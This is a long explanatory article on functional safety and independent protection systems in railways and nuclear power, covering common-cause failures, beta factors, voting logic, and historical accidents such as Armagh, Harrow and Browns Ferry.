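# Functional safety standards in aviation, nuclear power and rail: what they require of independent safety systems, and what carries over to autonomous robots

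## What an independent safety system is, and how much independence is worth

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system, usually an electrical or electronic one, acting correctly when needed. Engineers call each such action a safety function. Examples are automatically braking a train that has passed a red signal and shutting down an overheating reactor. A safety function is of little use if the event that creates the danger also disables it, and railways, nuclear power and civil aviation have all developed rules to prevent this, mostly after accidents. Nuclear regulators want protection separate from control. Railway standards require independence between items whose joint failure would be dangerous. Aviation authorities require that no single failure be catastrophic, but they let many functions share a computer. Makers of autonomous robots now face the same problem,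 with much less experience of dealing with it.

A steam boiler is a simple example of a plant with both a control system and a protection system. The control system runs the boiler in normal operation, reading a pressure sensor and turning the burner up or down to hold the steam at 10 bar. The protection system is a second unit, the pressure trip, which stays idle until the pressure reaches 12 bar and then cuts off the fuel, whatever the control system is doing. Once the fuel is off and the pressure is falling, the boiler is in a safe state, meaning the hazard is absent and will stay absent.

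Suppose the builder wired both units to one sensor to save money, and the sensor sticks at 9 bar. The low reading makes the controller turn up the burner. The real pressure rises but the reading stays at 9 bar, so the controller keeps adding heat. The trip receives the same reading, so it never acts. The stuck sensor has both caused the emergency and disabled the defence against it. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more items fail from one shared cause.

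A second sensor for the trip removes that fault, but if the controller and the trip both work by closing the same fuel valve, a valve that jams open defeats them both. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a pipeline and states that independent systems need their own sensors, logic and final elements, meaning the valves, switches or motors that carry out the action.

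Practice often falls short of this. On offshore platforms, the process shutdown system and the emergency shutdown system sometimes close the same valve, because there are many valves and little space. An industry guideline allows this if each system has its own solenoid (a small electrically operated valve that moves the large one) and the emergency system can still close the valve after the other solenoid fails. Lundteigen calls this partial independence, because both systems still rely on the same large valve. She also points out that some machines don't have separate control and safety systems. In railway signalling, an error in normal operation can put two trains on the same track, so engineers have to build the whole system to the standard of a safety system.

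### Kinds of independence

Independence means that a failure or error in one item neither causes nor accompanies a failure in another. It is used both to separate the trip from the controller and to provide redundancy, which means having more than one channel that can perform the same function. A channel is one complete path from sensor through logic to output. A boiler with two pressure trips has redundant protection, but a boiler with one trip and one controller does not, because the controller cannot do the trip's job.

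Two trips can still fail together in several ways, each with a different remedy. If they sit in one cabinet, one fire can destroy both, so the designer adds physical separation, either distance or a fire barrier. If they share wiring, a voltage surge can pass from one to the other, so the designer adds electrical isolation, such as a device that transmits the signal as light so no current can pass.

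Communication is harder to deal with, because a trip that takes its 12 bar limit from the controller over a data link can receive a wrong limit even when all the hardware works. EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling (published by the Dutch standards body NEN as *Railway applications*, 2018), classes this as a functional influence, as distinct from physical influences such as heat or stray current. It lists distances, insulation and voltage monitoring as measures for physical influences, but leaves the designer to work out measures for functional ones case by case.

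Diversity means using different designs, technologies or measured quantities, which helps prevent one mistake from affecting every channel. In a boiler, one trip might measure pressure and the other steam temperature, which rises with pressure. A spring-loaded relief valve adds more diversity because it needs neither a sensor nor electricity.

The last kind of independence is between people. An engineer who misunderstood the boiler when designing the trip will probably misunderstand it again when checking it, so safety standards generally separate the person who builds a system from the person who assesses it. NEN's edition defines independent roles as having no involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity, so separate job titles alone are not enough.

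### Random and systematic faults

How much a second channel helps depends on the type of fault. A random fault is a hardware failure caused by wear or chance, such as a cracked solder joint or a failed memory cell. Two identical trips will seldom suffer one in the same hour unless something external, such as heat or a power surge, affects both. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. If someone typed 21 bar instead of 12 into the specification, every trip built to it has the wrong limit. Likewise, two copies of a program given the same inputs make the same error at the same moment. Researchers spent decades testing whether two programs written by different teams do any better.

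Copying a channel therefore helps against random faults but not systematic ones. NEN's text of the railway standard treats random hardware failure as the only quantifiable part of safety integrity, and prescribes ways of working to address systematic faults. It grades both with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how reliable a safety function must be and how strictly its makers must develop it. A function at SIL 4, the highest level, must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and one at SIL 1 less than once in 100,000 hours.

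### What a second channel buys

For random faults in independent items, Annex B of the standard gives a short formula. Consider two identical items, each with a failure rate λ per hour, where the system becomes dangerous only if both are in a failed state at once. Let T be the time it takes to detect a fault in one item and enforce the safe state. Then

hazardous failure rate ≈ 2 × λ² × T

Either item may fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λ. Danger follows only if the other item fails before a person or an automatic check has dealt with the first fault, and the chance of that is about λ × T. Multiplying the rate by this chance gives the formula.

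NEN's worked example uses items that fail once in 10,000 hours on average, so λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour. If detection and shutdown take one hour, the pair fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about once in 5,700 years of continuous running. A single item would fail every fourteen months, so adding the second reduces the failure rate by a factor of 5,000.

Most of that gain comes from the short detection time. If a fault stays hidden until a maintenance visit and T is 1,000 hours, the formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, only five times better than one item alone. (The standard prints 10⁻⁵, a tenfold gain, with a warning that the approximation is poor at this point.) Without any means of detection, T becomes the lifetime of the equipment, and the second item adds very little because it may have failed years earlier. If an automatic test runs at regular intervals, a fault stays hidden for half an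 interval on average, so the designer can calculate from a target rate how often the test must run.

The formula depends on four assumptions, which the standard requires users to justify each time they apply it. Failure rates must be constant over time. The system must detect and neutralise every fault that could be dangerous in combination with a second fault. The product λ × T must be much smaller than 1. This assumption fails in the 1,000-hour case, where the product is 0.1. Finally, dangerous common-cause failures must be rare enough to ignore.

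The fourth assumption is the most likely to be wrong. An analyst can see a shared sensor on a drawing and include it in the calculation directly. Less visible causes, such as a bad batch of parts, a corrosive atmosphere or a technician who miscalibrates both units, are usually represented by a single number, the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) defines beta as the fraction of component failures that result in a common-cause failure. If λ is the failure rate of one item, shared failures disable both items at a rate of β × λ, and only the remaining (1 − β) × λ goes into the formula for independent faults.

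If beta is 1 per cent, a value chosen for illustration, shared failures occur at 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is fifty times the 2 × 10⁻⁸ that the formula gave for independent failures. Judged by the failure rate alone, the result moves from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 1 range when shared failures are included. The table adds the two contributions for several values of beta, with λ fixed at 10⁻⁴ per hour.

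| Time to detect a fault and enforce safety | No shared failures | Beta 1 per cent | Beta 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 24 hours | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Beta almost entirely determines how often both items fail when faults are detected quickly, but it hardly matters when detection is slow, because independent faults then have plenty of time to coincide. Cutting the detection time from one hour to one minute would not change the middle column. However good the testing, duplication cannot improve on a single item by more than a factor of about 1/β, which is 100 for a beta of 1 per cent and 10 for a beta of 10 per cent. In the one-hour case, beta would have to be 0.02 per cent for shared failures to be no more frequent than independent ones.

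In field data it is far higher than that. At SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and, with help from operating staff, classified the failures as independent or dependent. They proposed betas of 11 per cent for pressure safety valves, 12 per cent for shutdown valves, 15 per cent for gas detectors, fire detectors and process sensors, and 20 per cent for fire dampers. The industry's 2013 data handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent, and Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. Their betas are averages over very uneven experience, since some installations had no common-cause failures in a given equipment group and others had a great many. The handbook's next edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo,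 Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), gives 10 per cent for level sensors, but it draws its betas from the same field study and so hardly counts as separate confirmation.

American nuclear plants do better. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a general probability of 2 per cent that a failure disables both members of a pair, based on data from 1997 to 2015. That is half the value for 1991 to 2005. This is a share of failure events, whereas beta is a share of failed components, so the equivalent beta is roughly 4 per cent. Values again vary widely. The highest, about 15 per cent of events, is for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of cooling water, when extreme conditions clog them. A high value is to be expected there, because both screens in a pair filter the same water.

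More recent work in the same programme found a similar pattern. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.07 per cent of events overall but 3.47 per cent where the cause was environmental. Recorded common-cause events at American plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves statisticians with fewer events to estimate from. They plan to base the next update on data from 2011 to 2025.

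The illustrative 1 per cent is thus near the favourable end of measured values, and even at that value, shared failures are much more likely to disable the system than coinciding independent failures when detection is quick. Beta also summarises past failures of established types of equipment, so it cannot account for a mistake in new software that is present in every copy but has not yet been triggered.

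The obvious response is to add more channels, but the designer must then choose how many have to agree before the system acts, written as M-out-of-N. With one-out-of-two, either channel can shut the boiler down, so protection survives the loss of one channel, but a false alarm in either stops the plant. Two-out-of-two avoids many false stops but loses protection as soon as one channel fails to respond. Two-out-of-three is a common compromise because one faulty channel cannot block or cause a shutdown by itself. In general, an M-out-of-N arrangement still works after N − M channels have failed.

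The notation can mean different things in different industries. Process engineers usually count the votes needed to shut down, whereas railway engineers often count the votes needed to let a train proceed. So a railway two-out-of-two system, in which both computers must agree before a signal clears, gives the same protection as a one-out-of-two trip on a boiler.

A third channel protects very well against independent faults but adds little protection against shared causes of failure. In the one-hour example, requiring all three channels to fail before danger arises would cut the rate from independent faults several thousandfold. Ottermo and colleagues multiply beta by 0.5 when going from one-out-of-two to one-out-of-three, which only halves the shared failures. For two-out-of-three they multiply it by 2, because losing any two channels defeats the function. Once detection is fast, spending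 money on making two channels less alike will therefore often improve safety more than spending it on a third copy.

### Laws, guidance and standards

Whether these requirements are binding depends on the type of document that contains them. A law, or a regulation issued under one, binds everyone within its scope, and breaking it can bring penalties or the loss of a licence. Such texts are often short. Norway's offshore rules, as Hauge and colleagues quote them, require "sufficient independence between barriers" where more than one barrier is necessary, but give no figure for "sufficient".

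Official guidance makes such words specific by describing a way of meeting the rule that the regulator will accept. A company may choose another way if it can persuade the regulator that the result is as good, but many prefer not to try. Industry associations also write guidelines, such as the offshore one on shared valves, but these matter only as far as regulators and customers respect them.

A standard is a technical document that engineers, companies and other interested parties agree on in a committee under a standards body. Two examples are IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, and EN 50129, its counterpart for railway signalling. Standards are usually far more detailed than laws, and following one is voluntary unless a law or licence cites it or a buyer writes it into a contract. Even a voluntary standard can be hard to avoid in practice if a regulator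 treats compliance with it as evidence of compliance with the law.

Suppliers can face strong pressure to follow a standard even without a legal requirement, as the railway standard shows. The European Commission gave CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, a mandate to prepare it in support of the essential requirements of a railway directive. Each member country then had until May 2019 to adopt the text as a national standard and until November 2021 to withdraw any conflicting standard. According to the introduction to NEN's edition, public purchasers of signalling equipment in the European Community will refer to the document. A supplier that ignored it might break no law but would struggle to sell to railways.

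Not every provision in a standard is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex may be normative, meaning a supplier must meet it to claim compliance, or only informative. The annex with the two-item formula is normative, and in 2018 it gained material that had been informative in the previous edition. EN 50129 does not apply to systems that railways accepted before the standard existed, and it covers changes to those systems only as far as is reasonably practicable.

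## Railways make separate safety equipment compulsory, 1841 to the 1950s

A train cannot steer round an obstacle, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so somebody else has to make sure that the line ahead is empty. On the earliest railways, a signalman let a train go once a set number of minutes had passed since the last one, but he could not know whether the earlier train had broken down round the next bend.

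Block working separates trains by distance instead of time. The railway divides its line into sections and allows only one train at a time into each. Before letting a train into a section, the signalman telegraphs his colleague at the far end to ask him to accept it. The colleague accepts only if he has seen the previous train pass with a lamp on its last vehicle, which shows that it left no carriages behind. The North Midland Railway was using the telegraph in this way at Clay Cross tunnel by 1841. But block working depends on both men following the rules, and it does not stop a signalman from pulling the wrong lever.

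### Locking the levers together

Points are the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another at a junction. To save walking, railways brought the levers for points and signals together in one cabin, where a signalman could easily clear a signal for one route while the points were set for another. In 1856 John Saxby, who worked for the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, patented a way to move both with one pull, which Polunnio's *Saxby & Farmer* quotes as a "mode of working simultaneously the points and signals".

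In modern interlocking, the signalman must move the points before he can clear the signal (Calvert, 2004, *Principles of Interlocking*). This form reached Britain in 1859, when Colonel Yolland, a government inspector, refused to approve a junction at Willesden without it. The engineer Austin Chambers ran rods from the signals through holes in plates that the point levers moved, so a signal could clear only if its rod passed through every plate.

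In the tappet locking of 1870, each lever slides a flat metal blade with notches in its edge. A bar that can move sideways lies across the blades and carries wedges that fit the notches. When the signalman pulls lever 1, the sloping side of the notch in its blade pushes a wedge out. This slides the bar and drives another wedge into the notch in lever 2's blade, so that lever 2 cannot move.

Calvert gives the example of a small junction with five levers. Lever 1 clears the signal for trains heading to the main line, and lever 2 clears the signal for trains heading to the branch. Levers 3 and 4 clear the signals for trains coming back from those lines, and lever 5 moves the points. To send a train down the branch, the signalman must pull lever 5 before lever 2 will move. Pulling lever 2 then locks levers 1, 3, 4 and 5, so he has to put the signal back to stop before he can move the points.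 Five levers with two positions each have 32 combinations, but the locking allows only six: all signals at stop with the points either way, or one signal clear with the points set to match.

The locking has to engage at the start of a lever's travel and release only at the end. Otherwise a signalman who pulls two conflicting levers together can move both partway. Michael Lane's frame for the Great Western Railway (1865) had this weakness, and an American machine of 1875 failed under a concerted attempt to pull two levers at once.

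A lever's position also does not prove where the points are, since they may be 350 yards away at the end of a rod. If the rod breaks, the lever can move without moving the points. Railways therefore passed the signal wire through a lock that the points move, so the signal cannot clear unless the rails are in the right place. They also added a bolt to hold the points, and a bar beside the rail that must rise before the bolt can come out. The wheels of a passing train hold the bar down, so the points stay bolted.

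### Armagh and the Act of 1889

By 1873 the London and North Western Railway alone had about 13,000 levers. But the government could require block working only when a new line opened, so some older, quieter lines went without it. The branch from Armagh to Newry, in the north of Ireland, had opened in 1864, before block working was required, and still did not use it 25 years later.

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train of 15 vehicles, carrying mostly Sunday school children and their families, stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long climb out of Armagh. The railway clerk in charge decided to take it forward in two parts, and an assistant guard uncoupled the rear ten vehicles. Only a handbrake in the last carriage and a few stones under the wheels held them. When the engine backed up slightly to start, the front part bumped the rear part, which rolled away downhill. After a mile and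 a half it hit the next passenger train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes behind the excursion. By 8 July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and the railway had counted 260 injured.

Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, who wrote *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* for the Board of Trade, the department that then supervised railways, repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train. The handbrake held all ten vehicles, even when the front part bumped them. He concluded that either the guard had not applied the handbrake properly or a passenger had meddled with it after the guard got down, and he held the clerk most responsible. However, his remedy did not depend on staff behaving better.

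The excursion train had a continuous brake, which the driver could apply along the whole train, but it was not automatic. The driver applied it by drawing air out of a pipe, so once the crew parted the pipe, the rear vehicles had only the handbrake. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, and a parted pipe lets in air and applies them. Hutchinson thought that such a brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. Block working would have kept the second train at Armagh station, though it would not have stopped the runaway. The runaway would have crossed gentler and then level track before reaching the station, and Hutchinson expected the impact there to be much less severe.

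The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision. It said that the Board of Trade "may" order a company to do three things within a set time: adopt the block system on any line open to passengers, interlock the points and signals on those lines, and use continuous brakes on every train carrying passengers. Without such an order, the Act did not oblige a company to install anything. The brakes had to act instantly, respond to both driver and guards, work on every vehicle and be in daily use. They had to apply themselves "in the event of any failure in the continuity" of their action, which ruled out the kind fitted at Armagh. The Board had to consider the amount and type of traffic and hear the company before making an order. If a company disobeyed, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission to enforce the order.

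Cost is the most likely reason companies had held back. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that six weeks before the Act passed, T. W. Russell MP asked whether it was true that the Great Northern of Ireland worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system. On a quiet branch line, signal cabins, telegraph instruments and new brakes brought in no extra fares. Parliament evidently took the expense seriously, since the Act let companies borrow for the work at up to 5 per cent and give the new lenders priority over existing ones.

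### Making failure look like danger

The automatic brake works because the brakes come on unless something actively holds them off. William Robinson, an American inventor, had already applied the same idea to detecting trains. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) draws on his own account of how he developed his method.

Robinson's first system, which he installed at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870, used levers beside the track. As a train entered the section, its wheels pressed a lever that closed a circuit and set the signal to danger. As it left, they pressed another lever that cleared the signal. The system worked well, and Robinson then looked for faults in it. If a train broke in two, the front part cleared the signal and left the rear part unprotected. A train that came in from a siding never touched the entry lever. Worst of all, if a wire broke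 or the battery died, the signal showed clear to every train.

His closed track circuit of 1872 removed all these faults. Insulated joints separate the rails of one section from the next. A battery at one end sends a weak current along one rail, through a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While this current flows, the relay keeps a second circuit closed, which holds the signal at clear. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path. The relay then loses its current and opens the second circuit, and a counterweight swings the signal to danger. A single carriage left behind, a broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect, and a broken rail usually does too.

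Railway engineers call such equipment fail-safe, meaning that its likely failures lead to the safe state, though less likely ones may not. The American Railway Association warned that a defective relay, stray current or poor contact between wheel and rail could give a false clear signal with a train in the section. Cold weather made this more likely. One common relay released when the voltage fell to 0.1 at 70°F, but at 0°F it stayed energized until the voltage fell to 0.085, so a train with rusty wheels had more difficulty releasing it. Maintenance could also make the circuit less safe. When an unreliable circuit kept stopping trains, many railways added batteries, which kept the trains running but also made the relay more likely to stay energized when it should have released. In 2009, a stray signal in much later electronics falsely indicated a clear track and led to the Fort Totten collision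 in Washington.

This scheme works only if the relay releases when its current stops. In an ordinary relay, a spring may break, or a spark may weld the contacts together and leave the circuit permanently closed. Railways therefore developed their own relays, which are described in *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018) by the International Union of Railways (UIC). The most demanding class, type N, has a heavy moving part, the armature, that falls under its own weight when the current stops. The contacts that must open contain carbon, which does not weld as metal does. The report recommends at least 15 per cent carbon for contacts made from compressed powder, and 40 per cent for those made by impregnation.

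Type C relays are smaller and quicker and use less power, but their contacts may weld, so the circuit has to check that each relay has dropped before it allows the next step. This check works because the contacts are mechanically linked. If a contact that should have opened is stuck, the contacts that close when the relay drops cannot close. A type C circuit typically needs 20 to 50 per cent more contacts than an equivalent type N circuit. German-speaking countries mostly chose type C, and most others chose type N.

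A type N relay relies on gravity and the properties of carbon for its safety, with no second channel as backup. Engineers now call this approach inherent fail-safety. It avoids common-cause failures between channels, but designers must know very well how the part can fail, because nothing else protects against a failure they wrongly ruled out.

### From the signalman to the driver

By the early twentieth century, a well-equipped railway could prevent many signalmen's mistakes, but a driver could still run past a red signal. American railroads reported 26,297 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1906 and 1921, in which 4,326 people died. On 13 June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, ordered 49 large railroads to each install automatic train stop or train control on at least one full passenger locomotive division by 1 January 1925. These devices apply the brakes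 if the driver fails to respond to a danger ahead or the train exceeds a set speed.

The railroads' objections, unlike those of the British companies, are well documented. Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922) reports that they argued that no device was ready, that they needed more time for trials and that the equipment would reduce the capacity of busy lines. They also thought the money would save more lives if spent on block signals, steel carriages or bridges at road crossings. The Commission agreed that these things were desirable but replied that drivers would still miss signals when all of them were in place. It added that four collisions had cost the New York Central about $959,000 in claims for deaths and injuries.

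Trials on three railroads supported the Commission, though less strongly than the overall failure rate suggests. The devices operated about 660,000 times and gave a false clear 15 times, or once in 44,000 operations. Nearly all the operations were at clear signals, where a false clear could not occur. The devices correctly enforced caution or stop 2,998 times, so they failed about once in every 200 times they were needed. They also stopped trains unnecessarily 491 times, 418 of them because of faults in the signals rather than in the new devices.

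The railroads wanted an alert driver to be able to cancel the braking and carry on, since trains often had good reason to pass an automatic signal at stop. In its most important decision, the Commission struck out this option. It reasoned that the device existed to replace human judgement, and that a driver who could overrule it might do so in just the situation he had misread.

Its later rules relied more on the driver. A 1947 order, reported in *Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, required train stop, train control or continuous cab signals wherever any train ran at 80 mph or more. Cab signals alone only inform the driver, and a railroad could avoid installing any of the three by limiting its trains to 79 mph.

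By October 1952, Britain had equipped one region, the former Great Western Railway, with automatic warnings. On 8 October, a collision at Harrow and Wealdstone station, north-west of London, killed 112 people. In patchy fog, an express from Perth passed a signal at caution and two at danger, then hit a stationary local train at 50 to 60 mph. A second or two later, an express from London ran into the wreckage.

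The signalling had worked. In its *Report on the Double Collision which occurred on 8th October, 1952* (1953), the Ministry of Transport considered whether the signalman might have changed the signals in front of the Perth train. He needed at least 20 seconds to reset the levers, and the local train then took at least 140 seconds to run in and stand at the platform, so the signal had been at caution for at least 160 seconds before the impact. When it began showing caution, the express was more than a mile away from it, and a driver could see the signal from 733 yards at most on a clear day. The express driver therefore could not have seen it at clear. In the fog it was probably in view for about four seconds, and the Ministry could only suggest that he had relaxed his concentration.

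A warning in the cab would have given him another chance. The Great Western's system sounded one even if the electricity failed, as an MP reminded the minister later that month (Hansard (1952)). British Railways was already testing newer equipment, in which a permanent magnet between the rails triggers a warning in the cab and an electromagnet cancels it if the signal is clear. The warning therefore also sounds if the track equipment loses power. If the driver does not respond, the brakes come on, but he can acknowledge the warning and carry on, which the American commission had refused to allow in 1922. Reliability problems delayed the system. In July 1954 the minister told Parliament that it had improved but had not yet reached the standard needed for safety equipment (Hansard (1954)). It later became Britain's standard Automatic Warning System.

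Railway engineers of this period had an obvious safe state to aim for, because a stationary train is nearly always safer than a moving one. Stopping is safe, though, only if the brakes stay on and other trains keep away. The carriages at Armagh had stopped on a hill with nothing reliable to hold them, and the Harrow local was standing at a platform when an express hit it. The engineers also worked with levers, weights, coils and carbon, simple parts whose possible failures they could list and then correct the list from experience. They did not yet have to deal with computers, which have no natural tendency to stop a train when they fail.

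## Nuclear regulators separate protection from control, 1950s to 1984

A reactor is harder to make safe than a train because its fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and will melt if nothing cools it. A nuclear plant needs some equipment to stop the chain reaction within seconds and other equipment to keep the core under water for days afterwards. In American rules, the protection system is the sensors and logic that start both sets of equipment.

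### How a reactor trips

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods, which absorb neutrons, above the core. Sensors measure quantities such as the neutron level, the coolant pressure and the water level in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. Each channel compares its reading with a limit and sends a shutdown signal if the reading passes it. When enough channels send the signal, typically two out of three or two out of four, the logic cuts the voltage to a coil in each of two circuit breakers, which releases a mechanism that opens the breaker. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the two breakers are in series in the power supply to the rods, so if either one opens, the magnets release the rods and they fall into the core. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

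Like Robinson's track circuit, the design is fail-safe, because a broken wire or a failed power supply also drops the rods. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, and water pressure has to push them in.

Making emergency cooling fail safe is harder, because pumps need power and a valve that should open in one accident should stay shut in another. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015) therefore calls for trip functions to fail in the tripped state, but allows much of the emergency equipment to stay in its existing position.

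### One sensor for two jobs

The plant's controller needs many of the same measurements as the protection system, and sharing sensors means fewer holes in high-pressure pipework and less equipment to calibrate. A reactor has several channels for each measurement, so a shared sensor is less obviously dangerous than in the boiler example, where it disabled the only trip.

Suppose three channels, A, B and C, measure the water level in a steam generator. The reactor trips if any two read too low, and the controller that regulates the flow of water also uses A. If A sticks at a high reading, the controller reduces the flow and the real level falls. A cannot register the low level, so the reactor will trip only if B and C both work.

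If each channel has a probability p of having failed unnoticed, say 1 in 1,000, and channels fail independently, then with all three in service the trip fails only if at least two have failed. The probability of that is about 3p², or 3 in a million. Once A has stuck, the trip fails if either B or C has failed, which has a probability of about 2p, or 2 in 1,000. The same fault therefore creates the need for a trip and makes the trip nearly 700 times more likely to fail. If A were used only for protection, the fault would still weaken the trip but would not disturb the plant, and staff would have time to find it.

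A fourth channel solves the problem. Any two of the four can trip the reactor, so if A sticks, three working channels remain and the chance of failure is back to 3 in a million.

On 18 November 1958, a system that served both control and protection failed at High Temperature Reactor Experiment No. 3, a test reactor in Idaho, causing an accident that severely damaged the core. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a member of the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety, argued for separate control and protection instruments when he reviewed licence applications in 1966 and 1967.

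### The rules of 1967 to 1971

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. In July 1967 the AEC published draft design criteria for comment, including one on separating protection from control. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, issued its own proposed criteria for protection systems, IEEE 279, in 1968 and a final version in 1971.

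The best-known requirement in IEEE 279 is the single-failure criterion. As IEEE (1972) quotes it, no single failure within the protection system may prevent it from acting when needed. The criterion is strict because this failure comes on top of others. According to the NRC guidance, an analyst first assumes that any equipment not built to safety standards will either fail or keep working, whichever is worse for protection. The analyst then adds every failure that the accident itself would cause, and finally the single random failure. The analyst must also assume that any fault testing cannot reveal is already present, so it does not count as the single failure.

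IEEE 279 also covers cases like the stuck sensor, where one random failure can both make the control system create a dangerous condition and disable a protection channel meant to deal with it. The remaining channels must still be able to act after a second random failure. In the example above, two-out-of-four voting meets this requirement, but two-out-of-three does not. Any signal from a protection channel to the control system must also pass through an isolation device, so that an electrical fault in the controller cannot reach the protection channel.

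Another clause requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. Operators can start a trip by hand but cannot stop it halfway, just as American train drivers could not cancel automatic braking under the 1922 order.

In February 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission put the government's own version into law with its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which became Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50). Four of the criteria set out the independence a protection system needs.

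Criterion 21 applies the single-failure rule and adds that taking a channel out of service for repair must not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the applicant can show by other means that the system is reliable enough. Staff must also be able to test each channel while the reactor is running. The 1967 draft required at least two channels for each function, but the final text gives no number. The Commission counted several failures from one occurrence as a single failure, so the plant must withstand a fire that burns the cables of two channels.

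Criterion 22, on independence between redundant channels, requires that earthquakes, ordinary operation, maintenance, testing and accident conditions not cause the loss of the protection function. It also requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical".

Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state the applicant can show to be acceptable, if it is disconnected, loses power or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation.

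Criterion 24 requires protection to be separate from control, but allows the two to share a component or channel if losing it would leave a system that still meets every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. As under IEEE 279, a designer who wants to share a sensor usually has to add another channel.

The Commission admitted that the criteria were incomplete. The matters it had not yet worked out included "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems (common-cause failures). The regulation, NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, still contained this admission when checked in August 2026.

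IEEE has withdrawn IEEE 279, and a broader standard, IEEE 603, has replaced it for new plants. But according to NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), plants with construction permits from between January 1971 and May 1999 could still choose to meet IEEE 279 instead of the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. The American approach uses fixed design rules, while the railway standard sets numerical targets for each SIL. Under the NRC guidance, a calculated reliability figure is useful support but not sufficient proof.

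### The Browns Ferry fire

The criteria did not prevent a fire at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama that the Tennessee Valley Authority began building in 1967. Cables from the control room for units 1 and 2 ran through the floor into a single cable spreading room, and from there to equipment all over the plant. On 22 March 1975, workers were checking for air leaks where cables passed through the wall between this room and the reactor building. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* reports that one of them used a lit candle to look for a draught and set fire to a polyurethane foam seal.

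The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* puts the start of the fire at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, the controls and instruments for emergency cooling began to behave strangely. The operator tripped the reactor at 12:51, and three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling equipment. At about 1 pm the main steam valves closed, which cut off steam to the feedwater pumps and stopped the operators from sending the reactor's steam to the condenser.

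The fire burned for more than six hours and destroyed thousands of cables (Lochbaum, 2015, *Fire at the Nuclear Plant*). It disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for unit 1 and most of those for unit 2. The fire damaged the cables of both these systems and their backups (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The trip had worked, and the operators kept the core covered by lowering the pressure and using pumps that were not part of the emergency system.

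The Browns Ferry fire lasted longer because people were afraid to use water on it. Regulators had worried that water would short-circuit safety equipment, and had encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide systems in electrical areas instead. The cable spreading room had no fire hoses. According to NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), the agency's first fire expert thought that using water early would have greatly reduced the damage, and that regulators had ignored other industries' experience because they considered nuclear power a special case.

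A review group led by Hanauer, who had argued for separate instruments, published its lessons in February 1976 in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976). According to NRC's later *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*, the group found "serious design inadequacies" in the plant's fire protection and made more than 50 recommendations.

### Three feet or twenty

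A standard for separating cables already existed, but it came too late for the design of Browns Ferry. IEEE 384, first published in 1974, covers safety-grade electrical equipment, known in the United States as Class 1E. It sets minimum distances between the cables of redundant channels and allows barriers where space is too tight. In general plant areas, the 1974 edition required open cable trays to be at least 3 feet apart horizontally and 5 feet vertically. In a cable spreading room, which contains no pumps or high-energy pipes, the minimums were 1 foot horizontally and 3 feet vertically.

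The standard also restricts ordinary cables. If one runs beside the safety cables of channel A, it must stay with that channel or pass through an isolation device. Otherwise it could later run beside the cables of channel B and carry a fault from one channel to the other.

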